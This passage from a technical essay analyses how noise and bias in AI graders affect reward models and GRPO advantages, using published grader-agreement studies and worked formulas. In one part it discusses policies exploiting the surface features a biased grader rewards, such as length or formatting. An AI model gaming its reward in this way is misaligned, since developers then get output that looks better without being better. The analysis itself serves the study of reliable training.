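Two responses can also have the same content but different wording. The experiment in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* used 60 travel plans, each for a group of two to eight people with conflicting needs. The researchers made 55 versions of each plan, changing the presentation but keeping the itinerary, prices and compromises. Some versions discussed the travellers in a different order, for example, and others had new headings or paraphrased sentences. Three models scored every version from 1 to 10 at temperature zero, and scored each original five times.

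For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, the variance in scores was 1.10 between rewordings (a standard deviation of about one point) and 0.42 between exact repeats. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score on every exact repeat, so a repeatability test would have found no noise. But its score for one plan rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order of the travellers changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for five orderings of that plan ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

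Most of this variation is therefore stable error rather than noise between repeated gradings. In training, two equally good plans in the same group could get rewards a point or two apart because the policy arranged them differently.

The researchers assumed that a person would give every version the same score. That is doubtful for some versions, since a plan can be easier to follow in one arrangement than in another. A language model wrote some of the rewordings, though it worked from a structured record of the facts. But a simple rule produced the reordered versions, so the largest examples don't depend on how faithfully a model paraphrased.

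Changing the grading method had mixed effects. On the better plans for eight travellers, a rubric with five fixed dimensions cut the variance between Gemini's scores from 1.57 to 0.82. A checklist of yes-or-no questions, which resembles the usual set-up for rubric rewards, raised it to 2.22.

### Three graders and 32 models

Each grader also has its own tendencies, which add to this noise. The two graders in *The Coin Flip Judge?* reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions. Each majority came from 50 runs, so repeat noise can explain few of the seven disagreements, except where a grader was almost evenly split.

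Song and colleagues compared three of the strongest graders available in late 2025: Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The graders scored responses from 32 models to 100 writing prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Eight of the models were base models (trained only to continue text), 13 were instruction-tuned, and 11 were trained to reason at length before answering. Each grader scored every response from 1 to 10 on five criteria, at 11 temperatures between 0 and 1, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

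When the researchers averaged each model's scores over the 100 prompts, the three graders ranked the models almost identically. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.99. For single responses, the average ICC was 0.67 and the average Pearson correlation was 0.72. Claude and GPT had the highest correlation, at 0.77, followed by Gemini and GPT at 0.71 and Claude and Gemini at 0.69.

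Randomness in the graders' output explains only a small part of their disagreement. At temperature zero, the correlation between the graders' overall scores for single responses still averaged about 0.78.

Differences in graders' severity can make their disagreement look worse than it is for training. When the graders wrote their own rubrics for DeepSeek-R1's 100 responses, the highest and lowest scores were more than two points apart on 78 of them. Gemini gave the highest score 90% of the time and averaged 9.0, compared with 7.1 for Claude and 6.9 for GPT. GRPO would remove that constant difference. Claude and GPT were about equally severe, and their scores for the same response differed by 1.1 points on average. If their errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large, each grader's errors would have a standard deviation of about one point.

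Agreement also depended on the rubric. When each grader wrote its own rubric, using the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) raised the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.62 on two of the strongest models. Song and colleagues divided this increase by the final correlation and concluded that the rubric's structure accounts for about 62% of agreement.

The 62% figure compares two artificial conditions, so it doesn't show that 62% of the agreement in the main experiment was superficial. The starting point is also uncertain, because the correlations for the same two models were about twice as high (0.43 and 0.53) in the study's main test of self-written rubrics. In training, a grader normally applies one fixed rubric to all the responses to a prompt, so the results with a common rubric are more relevant.

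The study's appendix complicates its main example of shared error, the pitch deck for a tutoring company. In the appendix, Claude and GPT both describe the company as a provider of vocational education, to which China's ban on school tutoring would not obviously apply, and they object that the pitch never explains its regulatory position. The appendix also gives somewhat lower original scores, including 7.3 for financial credibility. The first grades were probably still too generous, because Claude and GPT later found that the pitch's financial figures contradicted one another. But this is a single case, and Song and colleagues picked it from those with the most disagreement.

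### Why 0.99 and 0.72 are compatible

The two correlations describe the same graders with the same errors. They are unequal because the differences the graders have to detect are larger, relative to those errors, in one case than in the other.

Suppose two graders make independent errors of the same size. The correlation between their scores is then

r = V_shared / (V_shared + V_error)

where V_shared is the variance of what both graders respond to, meaning true quality plus any shared error, and V_error is the variance of each grader's own errors. Three illustrative standard deviations on a 10-point scale are enough to reproduce the results: 1.7 points between models, 1.9 points between one model's responses to different prompts, and 1.2 points for each grader's error. The first is close to the study's data, in which the 32 models' average scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6. The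 last is roughly in line with the gap between Claude and GPT on DeepSeek-R1's responses.

For single responses, V_shared is 1.9² = 3.61 and V_error is 1.2² = 1.44. The correlation is 3.61 / 5.05, or 0.71.

For whole models, averaging over 100 prompts divides the standard deviation of each grader's errors by √100, to 0.12 points. V_shared is now 1.7² = 2.89 and V_error is 0.12² = 0.0144, so the correlation is 0.995.

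A GRPO group needs a different calculation from the previous two. Suppose that 16 responses by one policy to one prompt have a true standard deviation of 0.6 points. Each response has its own reward, so grading errors don't average out and V_error is 1.44 again. V_shared is only 0.36, so the correlation falls to 0.36 / 1.80, or 0.20.

If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation can be converted into the chance that two graders put a pair of responses in the same order:

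P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

| What the graders compare | Spread of quality | Grader error | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, averaged over 100 prompts | 1.7 | 0.12 | 0.995 | 97% |
| One model's responses to different prompts | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 75% |
| One model's responses to the same prompt | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 56% |

Two graders that almost always agree about which model is better could therefore agree only slightly more than half the time about which of two responses to reinforce.

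Agreement about models is also high partly because the 32 models differed so much. Their average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, so any competent grader could tell the best from the worst. If the models' true average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the same graders and 100 prompts would give a correlation of 0.86.

This calculation assumes that a grader's errors on different prompts are independent. If a grader favored one model's style on every prompt, averaging would not remove that bias. The correlation of 0.99 implies that any such biases were either small compared with the differences between models or shared by all three graders.

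### Do graders agree less about better models?

Song and colleagues found that graders agreed less about responses from models with higher average scores. The rank correlation between a model's average score and graders' agreement about its responses was −0.51. At temperature zero, agreement averaged 0.81 for base models, 0.77 for instruction-tuned models and 0.76 for reasoning models. It was 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.67 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the two models with the highest scores.

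The researchers' explanation is that weak responses have flaws every grader can see, whereas graders judging strong responses fall back on superficial features such as formatting and tone. If this is right, graders are least reliable on strong responses, which are the ones developers most want to improve.

A simpler explanation, which the study doesn't rule out, is that strong models' scores fall in a narrower range, which lowers the correlation even if the graders' errors stay the same size. A base model may write a passable answer to one prompt and nonsense in reply to the next, while a strong model answers nearly every prompt fairly well. With a grader error of 1.2 points in both cases, a spread of 2.5 points between responses gives a correlation of 0.81, and a spread of 1.5 points gives 0.61. These are almost exactly the values for the average base model and for DeepSeek-R1.

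The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the study's exceptions, fits this explanation well. It had the lowest average score, 1.22, and the lowest agreement, just under 0.60. On a scale that starts at 1, that average means nearly all its scores were at the bottom, which leaves hardly any variation for graders to agree about. Song and colleagues instead suggest that its responses were so incoherent that graders disagreed on how to penalise them.

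To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the size of the graders' errors on each model's responses, as well as the correlations. A narrow range is a problem for training even if the grader gets no worse. If the differences between responses shrink as a policy improves and the grader's errors don't, error makes up more of the variation in reward.

### Agreement between responses to the same prompt

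A more basic limitation of the 0.72 figure as a guide to training is that Song and colleagues calculated it for one model at a time, across its responses to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt. Comparing across prompts can raise agreement, because all graders give lower scores to answers to harder prompts. It can also lower agreement, because one grader may score every answer to a prompt lower than another grader does, a difference that would cancel within a group. Agreement within a group could therefore be higher or lower than 0.72.

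The best evidence comes from research on best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several responses and a grader picks one. Like GRPO, best-of-n selection depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from similar versions of Llama. GPT-5 scored the responses from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores from an existing dataset.

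Across all responses, the correlation was 0.47. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, it was 0.27. The reason is that 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within

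With r_within at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts had better answers overall, which doesn't help a grader choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random choice. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice.

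An easy comparison can hide a grader's difficulty in telling similar responses apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the similar responses.

The pattern held for five other graders on a sample of 500 prompts, though the size of the drop varied:

| Grader | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement achieved |
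|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Landesberg took the reference scores as given, but they may not match what people would prefer. GPT-5.2's lead could mean that it judges better, or only that it resembles whatever produced those scores. A test on mathematics problems avoids this problem because each answer is either right or wrong. In that test, the correlation within prompts was 0.30, which was closer to the overall correlation of 0.38 than in the test with reference scores, because differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness.

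Coarse scoring is part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. In a matched test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4%. When the scores tied but the reference favored one response, GPT-5's direct choices were right 78.5% of the time, so it could often pick the better response even when it had scored both the same.

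In some tests, however, direct comparison did worse than scoring each response separately. When GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs among four responses, its choices achieved 12% of the possible improvement, against 26% when it scored each response. GPT-5 achieved 69% with comparisons and 80% with scores, though that test covered only 40 prompts.

Most of these results compare a grader with reference scores, but Landesberg also compared AI graders with each other. Scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.84 across all responses and 0.54 among responses to the same prompt. Scores from the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 and 0.29 with those from GPT-5.2.

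A small pilot came closest to the conditions of GRPO. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.2 graded them. The correlation between the two graders was 0.70 across all responses and 0.29 within prompts. GPT-4.1-mini gave both responses the same score in 69% of pairs. By GPT-5.2's scores, the responses that GPT-4.1-mini picked achieved only 2% of the possible improvement over random choice. Because the pilot had only 96 responses, the data are consistent with a within-prompt correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

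Graders can agree much more within a prompt when the responses vary more, as they did on Sunkavalli's student essays, where the correlation was about 0.72. The illustrative value of 0.20 is at the low end of what these studies found. By the formula for pairs, two graders would order 59% of pairs the same way at a correlation of 0.29, and 68% at 0.54.

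## What a reward model learns from inconsistent labels

Two graders that order 68% of pairs the same way disagree on the other 32%. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if they make mistakes equally often and independently, each gets about 20% of pairs wrong (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). At 59% agreement, each would get about 29% wrong. A reward model trained on labels with error rates like these performs surprisingly well if the errors are random, but badly if they correlate with some feature of the responses.

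### Random flips

Let Δ be the true reward gap between responses y₁ and y₂. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a label favours y₁ with probability p = σ(Δ). Now suppose that chance reverses a share e of all labels, whatever the prompt and responses. An observed label can favour y₁ because it originally favoured y₁ and stayed that way, or because it originally favoured y₂ and flipped. The observed preference rate is therefore

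q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With enough labels, the fitted gap approaches log( q / (1 − q) ), the value that reproduces this rate. With a true gap of 1 and 20% of labels flipped, the preference rate falls from 0.73 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.64, and the learned gap is about 0.57.

If each label is flipped with probability e, a preference rate of p becomes q, where q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). When e is below one half, flips pull every preference rate towards 50% but never across it, so the reward model still ranks the better response higher. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and above it the model learns every preference backwards.

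| Flip rate | Observed preference rate | Learned gap (true gap 1) | Largest gap the labels can show | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 1.00 | No limit | 1× |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 2.20 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.39 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 25× |

The last column comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which showed that a suitably corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as clean data would require for the same guarantee.

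Large gaps shrink most, because even a very poor response wins at least 20% of its comparisons when 20% of labels are flipped. A true gap of 5 becomes 1.36, only a little more than twice the learned value for a gap of 1. The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If three responses are spaced one point apart, the neighbouring pairs imply a total gap of 1.14 between the best and the worst, while direct comparisons of those two imply 0.99. No set of scores fits both, so the learned scores are a compromise. They still rank the responses correctly when every response is compared with every other equally often.

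### How much random noise training tolerates

Experiments broadly support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with half its labels replaced by random ones, which should reverse about a quarter of all the labels, still scored 75.7% on RewardBench and 62.9% on RM-Bench. Both benchmarks test whether a reward model prefers the better response. With all labels random, the model scored 53.2% and 45.2%, or about chance.

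*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is the standard study of how label noise affects policies. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, the researchers trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model of 770 million parameters wrote eight responses per prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs by the true scores, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. They then counted how often its responses after training beat its responses from before.

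Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The last column of the table may explain the difference. Going from 10% to 20% noise leaves the labels worth a little over half as much, while going from 30% to 40% leaves them worth a quarter as much. The trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time at 45% noise, but at 50% it did slightly worse than before training.

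These rates are realistic. Gao and colleagues collected published comparisons in which AI labels differed from human labels on 22% of summaries and 15–34% of MT-Bench conversations. Crowd workers differed from experts about as often.

They also tried three ways of making labels wrong: flipping them at random, flipping them more often when the true scores were close, and adding random errors to the scores before comparing them. All three did similar damage at the same noise rate, so they concluded that the rate of noise matters but not the type. But none of the three methods favoured a particular kind of response, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a grader biased toward long answers.

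### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flips are random and their rate is known, a reward model can undo them. Write L(a, b) for the usual loss on a label that prefers a to b. The robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues is

[ (1 − e) L(y⁺, y⁻) − e L(y⁻, y⁺) ] / (1 − 2e)

where y⁺ is the response that the label favours. With e at 0.2, the model counts each label at 1.33 times its normal strength and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. On a flipped label this pushes even harder in the wrong direction. Averaged over flipped and unflipped labels, though, the losses for the wrong preference cancel, and what remains is exactly the loss on the correct label. The learned gap in the example returns from 0.57 to 1.

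Practitioners already used a similar loss with a plus sign instead of the minus and no division. This conservative version treats each label as only 80% certain, much as the first RLAIF system limited its grader's confidence. It keeps the model from fitting individual wrong labels with extreme scores, but it also applies the flip formula a second time, which shrinks the learned gap further, from 0.57 to 0.34.

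Chowdhury and colleagues tested both on a toy problem in which GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which had a maximum of 1. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs with clearly different scores, then trained on those pairs.

| Loss | Average true reward with a reward model | Average true reward with DPO |
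|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 40% flipped | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Conservative, 40% flipped | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Robust, 40% flipped | 0.94 | 0.99 |

This test favored the robust loss because the flips were random and the researchers knew the flip rate. Outside such a test, developers have to guess the rate. Suppose they assume 20% when the real rate is 10%. For a pair with a true score gap of 3, the corrected target is then a preference probability of 1.10. No gap can produce a probability above 1, so the loss keeps pushing the two scores apart without limit.

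### Errors that follow a feature

Suppose instead that a grader adds 0.3 points to a response for every 100 words. Its labels then follow σ(Δ + 0.3d), where d is the difference in length in hundreds of words. This is still a Bradley-Terry model, so the reward model fits it perfectly and learns a score equal to true quality plus 0.3 points per 100 words.

With a length bonus of 1.5 points for 500 extra words, a response that is one point better but 500 words shorter scores half a point lower. Collecting a thousand times as many labels would only make the estimate of that bonus more precise. The same is true of bonuses for polish, a confident tone or any other feature the reward model can detect.

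The overall share of wrong labels is a poor measure of the harm they do, because the errors may be concentrated in one kind of pair. If a grader gets 10% of labels wrong, the errors would be harmless if they were random. But if they all fall on one-eighth of the pairs, for example those in which a polished answer contains a factual mistake, then 80% of the labels on those pairs are wrong. With e = 0.8, the flip formula turns a true gap of 1 into a learned gap of −0.57, so the reward model ranks those pairs in the wrong order, though it ranks the other seven-eighths correctly.

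Consistent labelling errors are also hard to find. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 6.1% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which come from a language model, against 39% and 48% in two datasets labelled by people. But Cleanlab can miss consistent errors. A consistent preference for length is easy to predict, so the labels it produces agree with the model's predictions and aren't flagged. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that the AI labels are more accurate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which sets aside labels that clash with those of similar responses, may also fail when the errors look as systematic as the correct labels.

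In a later paper, *CleanRM*, an overlapping team (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate the label error rate for each response separately. They point out that noisy labels alone generally can't reveal these rates, so they kept 5% of the training labels clean as a reference and corrupted the rest at rates that varied by response. Each label marked a single response as good or bad, whereas most reward models learn from pairs of responses. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average label.

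| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all labels | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| A separate rate for each response | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Using a single error rate gave between a quarter and a half of the full method's improvement. But the "clean" labels in UltraFeedback also come from an AI grader, so on that dataset the method recovered the grader's original labels, including any bias in them.

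Better reward models also led to better policies, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In *CleanRM*, the correction raised R² on the safety dataset by 0.15, and the score of a policy trained with GRPO on the improved rewards rose from 0.67 to 0.79 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. In the team's earlier paper, a gain of 0.13 in R² raised a different policy's score only from 0.73 to 0.75.

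### Close pairs

Graders make most of their mistakes on pairs of responses that are similar in quality, which are also the pairs a reward model can learn most from. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information one label gives about the reward gap between two responses is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first is preferred. This is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.045 for a gap of 3, where the outcome is nearly certain beforehand. One label on the even pair therefore gives as much information as five or six on the lopsided pair.

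A reward model needs some inconsistency in the labels to learn how much better one response is than another. If a grader always chose the better response, even when it was only slightly better, the labels would be the same for a gap of 0.1 as for a gap of 10, and the reward model could learn only the order of the responses.

Close pairs do little harm as long as labels favour the better response more than half the time. In Gao and colleagues' model of this noise, a label favours the better response with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses and a larger γ means more noise. A reward model fitted to such labels learns Δ/γ, so every gap is divided by the same γ and the responses keep their order.

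When Gao and colleagues trained only on pairs that the true reward model separated with at least 80% confidence, their policies improved if the errors clustered on close pairs, even though the filter removed more than half of the data. The filter didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It also required the true scores, which nobody has in practice. The usual substitute is to discard pairs on which graders split, but this also removes examples of the fine distinctions that a reward model has to make between responses from one policy.

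Close pairs can mislead a reward model when most of their labels are wrong. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studied this with simulated robots that learn to move from comparisons between short recordings. A program labelled each pair by true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10–40% of the labels in different patterns. One pattern flipped labels mainly when two movements looked alike. Another flipped every label on the pairs that the current reward model found hardest to separate, which trained it to prefer the worse recording in each of those pairs. The returns below are for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and higher is better.

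| Labels flipped | At random | On similar movements | On the closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 |
| 20% | 555 | 568 | 455 |
| 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |

The pattern didn't hold for a walking robot, where flipping the labels on the closest pairs did less damage than random flips at rates up to 30%. Each figure is an average of five runs, which often differed widely.

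All these runs used RIME, an algorithm designed to remove random label errors. RIME keeps labels that match its reward model's predictions and reverses those that conflict strongly with them. Once the reward model has learned a systematic error, RIME can therefore keep the wrong labels and reverse the correct ones. On HalfCheetah, RIME was not consistently the best of four algorithms in 94% of cases, although the other three had no method for handling noise.

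Li and colleagues also let AI graders label pairs of images from CartPole, in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The smallest grader, with 7 billion parameters, got 45.8% of the pairs wrong. The policy still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random (closer to zero is better). Most of the grader's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where getting the order wrong does little harm.

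This protection disappeared with better graders. A 32-billion-parameter model got 7% of pairs wrong, and the policy trained using its labels reached −158, compared with −22 when 7% of labels were wrong at random. The larger graders had only one run each, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to doubt that AI graders' errors are generally less harmful than random ones.

### Labels from several graders

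Pooling labels from several graders dilutes any preference that only one of them has. If one grader in three adds 0.3 points per 100 words and each pair goes to a grader at random, the reward model learns a bonus of roughly 0.1 points per 100 words. But if that grader labels all the medical prompts, medical answers get the full bonus. A preference that all the graders share keeps its full size however the pairs are assigned.

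Pooled labels don't reproduce the average of the graders' scores, because each label counts equally however strong the grader's preference. Suppose three graders think response 1 is better by one point, while a fourth notices an invented citation in response 1 and thinks response 2 is better by five. Their scores favour response 2 by half a point on average. But the pooled preference rate is 55% for response 1, so the reward model scores response 1 higher by 0.2. If the graders always choose the response they score higher, the rate rises to 75% and the lead to 1.1.

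Graders may also apply different standards. In an example from Pan and colleagues, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. They treat the practical one as the correct choice and count labels favoring the empathetic one as noise, but a developer could reasonably decide the opposite. Song and colleagues describe a model that answered a request for a story with an elaborate outline. Gemini gave it 9.7 for its ideas, GPT gave it 7.1, and Claude gave it 3.0 because it wasn't a story. A reward model trained on all three graders' labels would learn a moderate penalty for outlines that matches none of the graders' standards.

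In the worst case, pooling labels erases the graders' preferences. Suppose one grader ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three graders then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The reward model can only balance these labels by giving all three responses the same score, even though each grader had a firm ranking.

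### Do better rubrics give better training labels?

Song and colleagues ran a small training test. They made two sets of preference labels for their writing prompts, one with the benchmark's ordinary rubrics and one with the graders' own knowledge-based rubrics, and used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on each set. With the ordinary labels, true quality peaked at step 400 and then declined. With the knowledge-based labels, it held up until step 1,200.

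The researchers suggest that the ordinary labels rewarded surface features, which training then exploited. This is plausible and consistent with how a reward model treats errors that follow a feature. But the result doesn't show that disagreement between graders caused the earlier decline. If anything, it is evidence against that explanation, because the knowledge-based rubrics had made the study's graders agree less, and their labels should have been worse if disagreement were the main problem.

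The later peak could also be a result of slower training. Noisier labels produce smaller learned gaps, and a model that learns from smaller gaps may move away from the starting model more slowly and take longer to reach the point where quality starts to fall. Step counts can't distinguish a better training signal from a weaker one. That would require comparing the quality of the two models at their peaks, or at the same distance from the starting model.

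The measure of true quality may also be unreliable. The experiment had no human ratings, so the measure presumably came from AI graders too, and a grader that uses knowledge-based rubrics would favour a model trained on them. Song and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covered one model and a subset of the tasks. A stronger test would randomly flip labels in one set until both sets had the same level of agreement, repeat the training several times, and have people judge the results.

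## How scoring noise enters the policy update

A reward model averages out some of a grader's random errors because it is trained to fit many labels. When the grader's score is used directly as the reward, its errors reach the policy without that averaging.

### The noisy advantage

Let the grader's score for response i be rᵢ = qᵢ + ξᵢ. Here qᵢ is true quality, and ξᵢ is whatever error the grader makes on that particular response. Severity and the grader's view of the prompt are the same for the whole group, so they can be left out. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which gives

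rᵢ − r̄ = (qᵢ − q̄) + (ξᵢ − ξ̄)

The observed gap from the group mean is the true gap plus the response's own error minus the group's mean error.

Each response's advantage depends on the gap between its score and the group mean, so an error on one response affects all the others. If a grader overrates one of eight responses by 4 points, the group mean rises by 0.5. That response's gap is then 3.5 points too high, and the other seven gaps are each 0.5 too low. As a result, a correctly scored response that is slightly above average can end up with a negative advantage.

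If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of ξᵢ − ξ̄ is σ²(1 − 1/G), where G is the number of responses in the group. This is slightly smaller than σ² because the mean that GRPO subtracts from each response's score includes that response's own error.

The group mean would be an imperfect baseline even with a perfect grader. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, note that the mean of 4 to 16 responses is a rough estimate of the policy's expected reward. In about half of groups it is too low, which inflates every advantage in the group. A bad response can also get a positive advantage because the others are worse. If the pass mark is 5 and four responses score 1, 1, 2 and 4, the mean is 2, so training reinforces the response that scored 4 even though it failed.

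One remedy is to use the pass mark in place of the group mean whenever the mean is lower. The drawback with an AI grader is that its severity then no longer cancels out.

### How often the policy moves the right way

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of true quality among the responses to one prompt, divided by σ². *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* uses it to calculate how often GRPO gives the right sign to a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean:

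P(right sign) = Φ( √SNR / √(1 − 1/G) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula comes from considering a response whose true quality is above the group mean by s, the standard deviation of true quality. Its advantage is positive unless the error ξᵢ − ξ̄ is below −s. This error has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − 1/G), so the advantage is positive with probability Φ( s / (σ√(1 − 1/G)) ), where s/σ is the square root of the SNR.

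For a group of eight with an SNR of 1, the update makes a response that is clearly better than the group average more likely with probability 0.86. The illustrative values used earlier for a GRPO group, a true spread of 0.6 points and a grader error of 1.2, give an SNR of 0.25. The probability is then Φ(0.5 / 0.935), or about 0.70, so about three in ten of these better responses would become less likely.

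A larger group gives the policy more responses to learn from, but it doesn't make the sign of each one more reliable. With 64 responses, the probability is 0.69.

The formula assumes that errors are independent of each other and normally distributed. It also describes a fairly easy case, as the paper acknowledges, because most responses are less than one standard deviation from the mean. If true quality is normally distributed too, the probability for a response chosen at random is

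1/2 + arctan(√SNR) / π

The sign is correct for 75% of responses at an SNR of 1 and 65% at 0.25. Many of the additional errors at the lower SNR are on responses close to the mean, where a wrong sign does little harm.

The SNR can also be calculated from the correlation r between two graders' scores within a prompt. If the graders' errors are independent and equally large, the SNR is r / (1 − r). The table applies this formula, for groups of eight, to the illustrative value and to three of the correlations reported earlier.

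| Correlation within prompts | SNR | Right sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Right sign, random response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (illustrative) | 0.25 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.29 (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.2, pilot) | 0.41 | 75% | 68% |
| 0.54 (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2) | 1.17 | 88% | 76% |
| 0.72 (graders of student essays) | 2.57 | 96% | 82% |

These figures are likely to be too high, because errors that both graders share raise their correlation and so count as quality.

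### When the errors belong to one grader

A scoring error affects a single update the same way whether or not it would recur if the grader scored the response again, because each response has its own error in either case. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* estimates σ² by rewording responses, which captures some errors that would recur as well as the variation between repeated scorings.

Stable errors, however, undermine the assumption that errors are independent. Responses from one policy share many features, and a grader's stable errors often depend on those features. Suppose a grader adds a point for a bulleted list. If all eight responses contain a list, the bonus cancels when the group mean is subtracted. If only four do, then before scaling, the advantages are half a point too high for those four and half a point too low for the others.

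The paper gives correlated errors as one reason why its formula is optimistic, but correlation can also help. If every pair of errors in a group has a correlation of ρ, subtracting the mean removes the shared part and leaves a variance of σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/G). With ρ at 0.5, an SNR of 0.25 therefore has the same effect as an SNR of 0.5 with independent errors, and the probability of the right sign rises from 0.70 to 0.78. Correlation does harm when only some of the responses in the group share an error.

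Random errors average out over many updates, but a bonus for lists does not. Suppose half the responses to every prompt contain a list, and the bonus is only 0.2 points. With the spread and error used above, the random difference between the average scores of the two halves of a group of eight has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, much larger than the bonus. Averaged over 1,000 groups, that standard deviation falls to 0.03 points, much smaller than the bonus.

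Recommender systems provide an example of errors that are fresh draws. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer Reddit users who had asked for recommendations, such as films. For each request, the policy writes eight ranked lists. The standard method rewards the lists for matching the suggestions of one person who replied, and uses other people's replies in other training examples. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in advantages.

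Having a different person grade each response adds a lot of noise to the rewards, but no individual's taste sets the direction of training. When a single AI grader supplies every reward, its taste can set that direction.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise

GRPO's last step divides each response's gap from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. This scales every gap in the group by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their signs or the SNR within the group. It does change how much each group counts, because the squared advantages now have the same average in every group, whether the scores differed greatly or hardly at all.

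Li and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which seven of eight responses get the same reward and the eighth gets δ more. The standard deviation is δ/√8 (dividing by seven rather than eight), so δ cancels when each reward's gap from the mean is divided by it. The eighth response gets an advantage of 7/√8, or 2.47, and the others get −0.35, however small δ is. The table compares this with leaving the gaps unscaled and with dividing them by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts, here assumed to be 1.5. Each cell gives the eighth response's advantage and then that of the other seven.

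| Scores | No scaling | Batch scaling | Group scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 2s and a 9 | +6.13, −0.88 | +4.08, −0.58 | +2.47, −0.35 |
| Seven 7s and an 8 | +0.88, −0.13 | +0.58, −0.08 | +2.47, −0.35 |
| Seven 7.0s and a 7.1 | +0.09, −0.01 | +0.06, −0.01 | +2.47, −0.35 |

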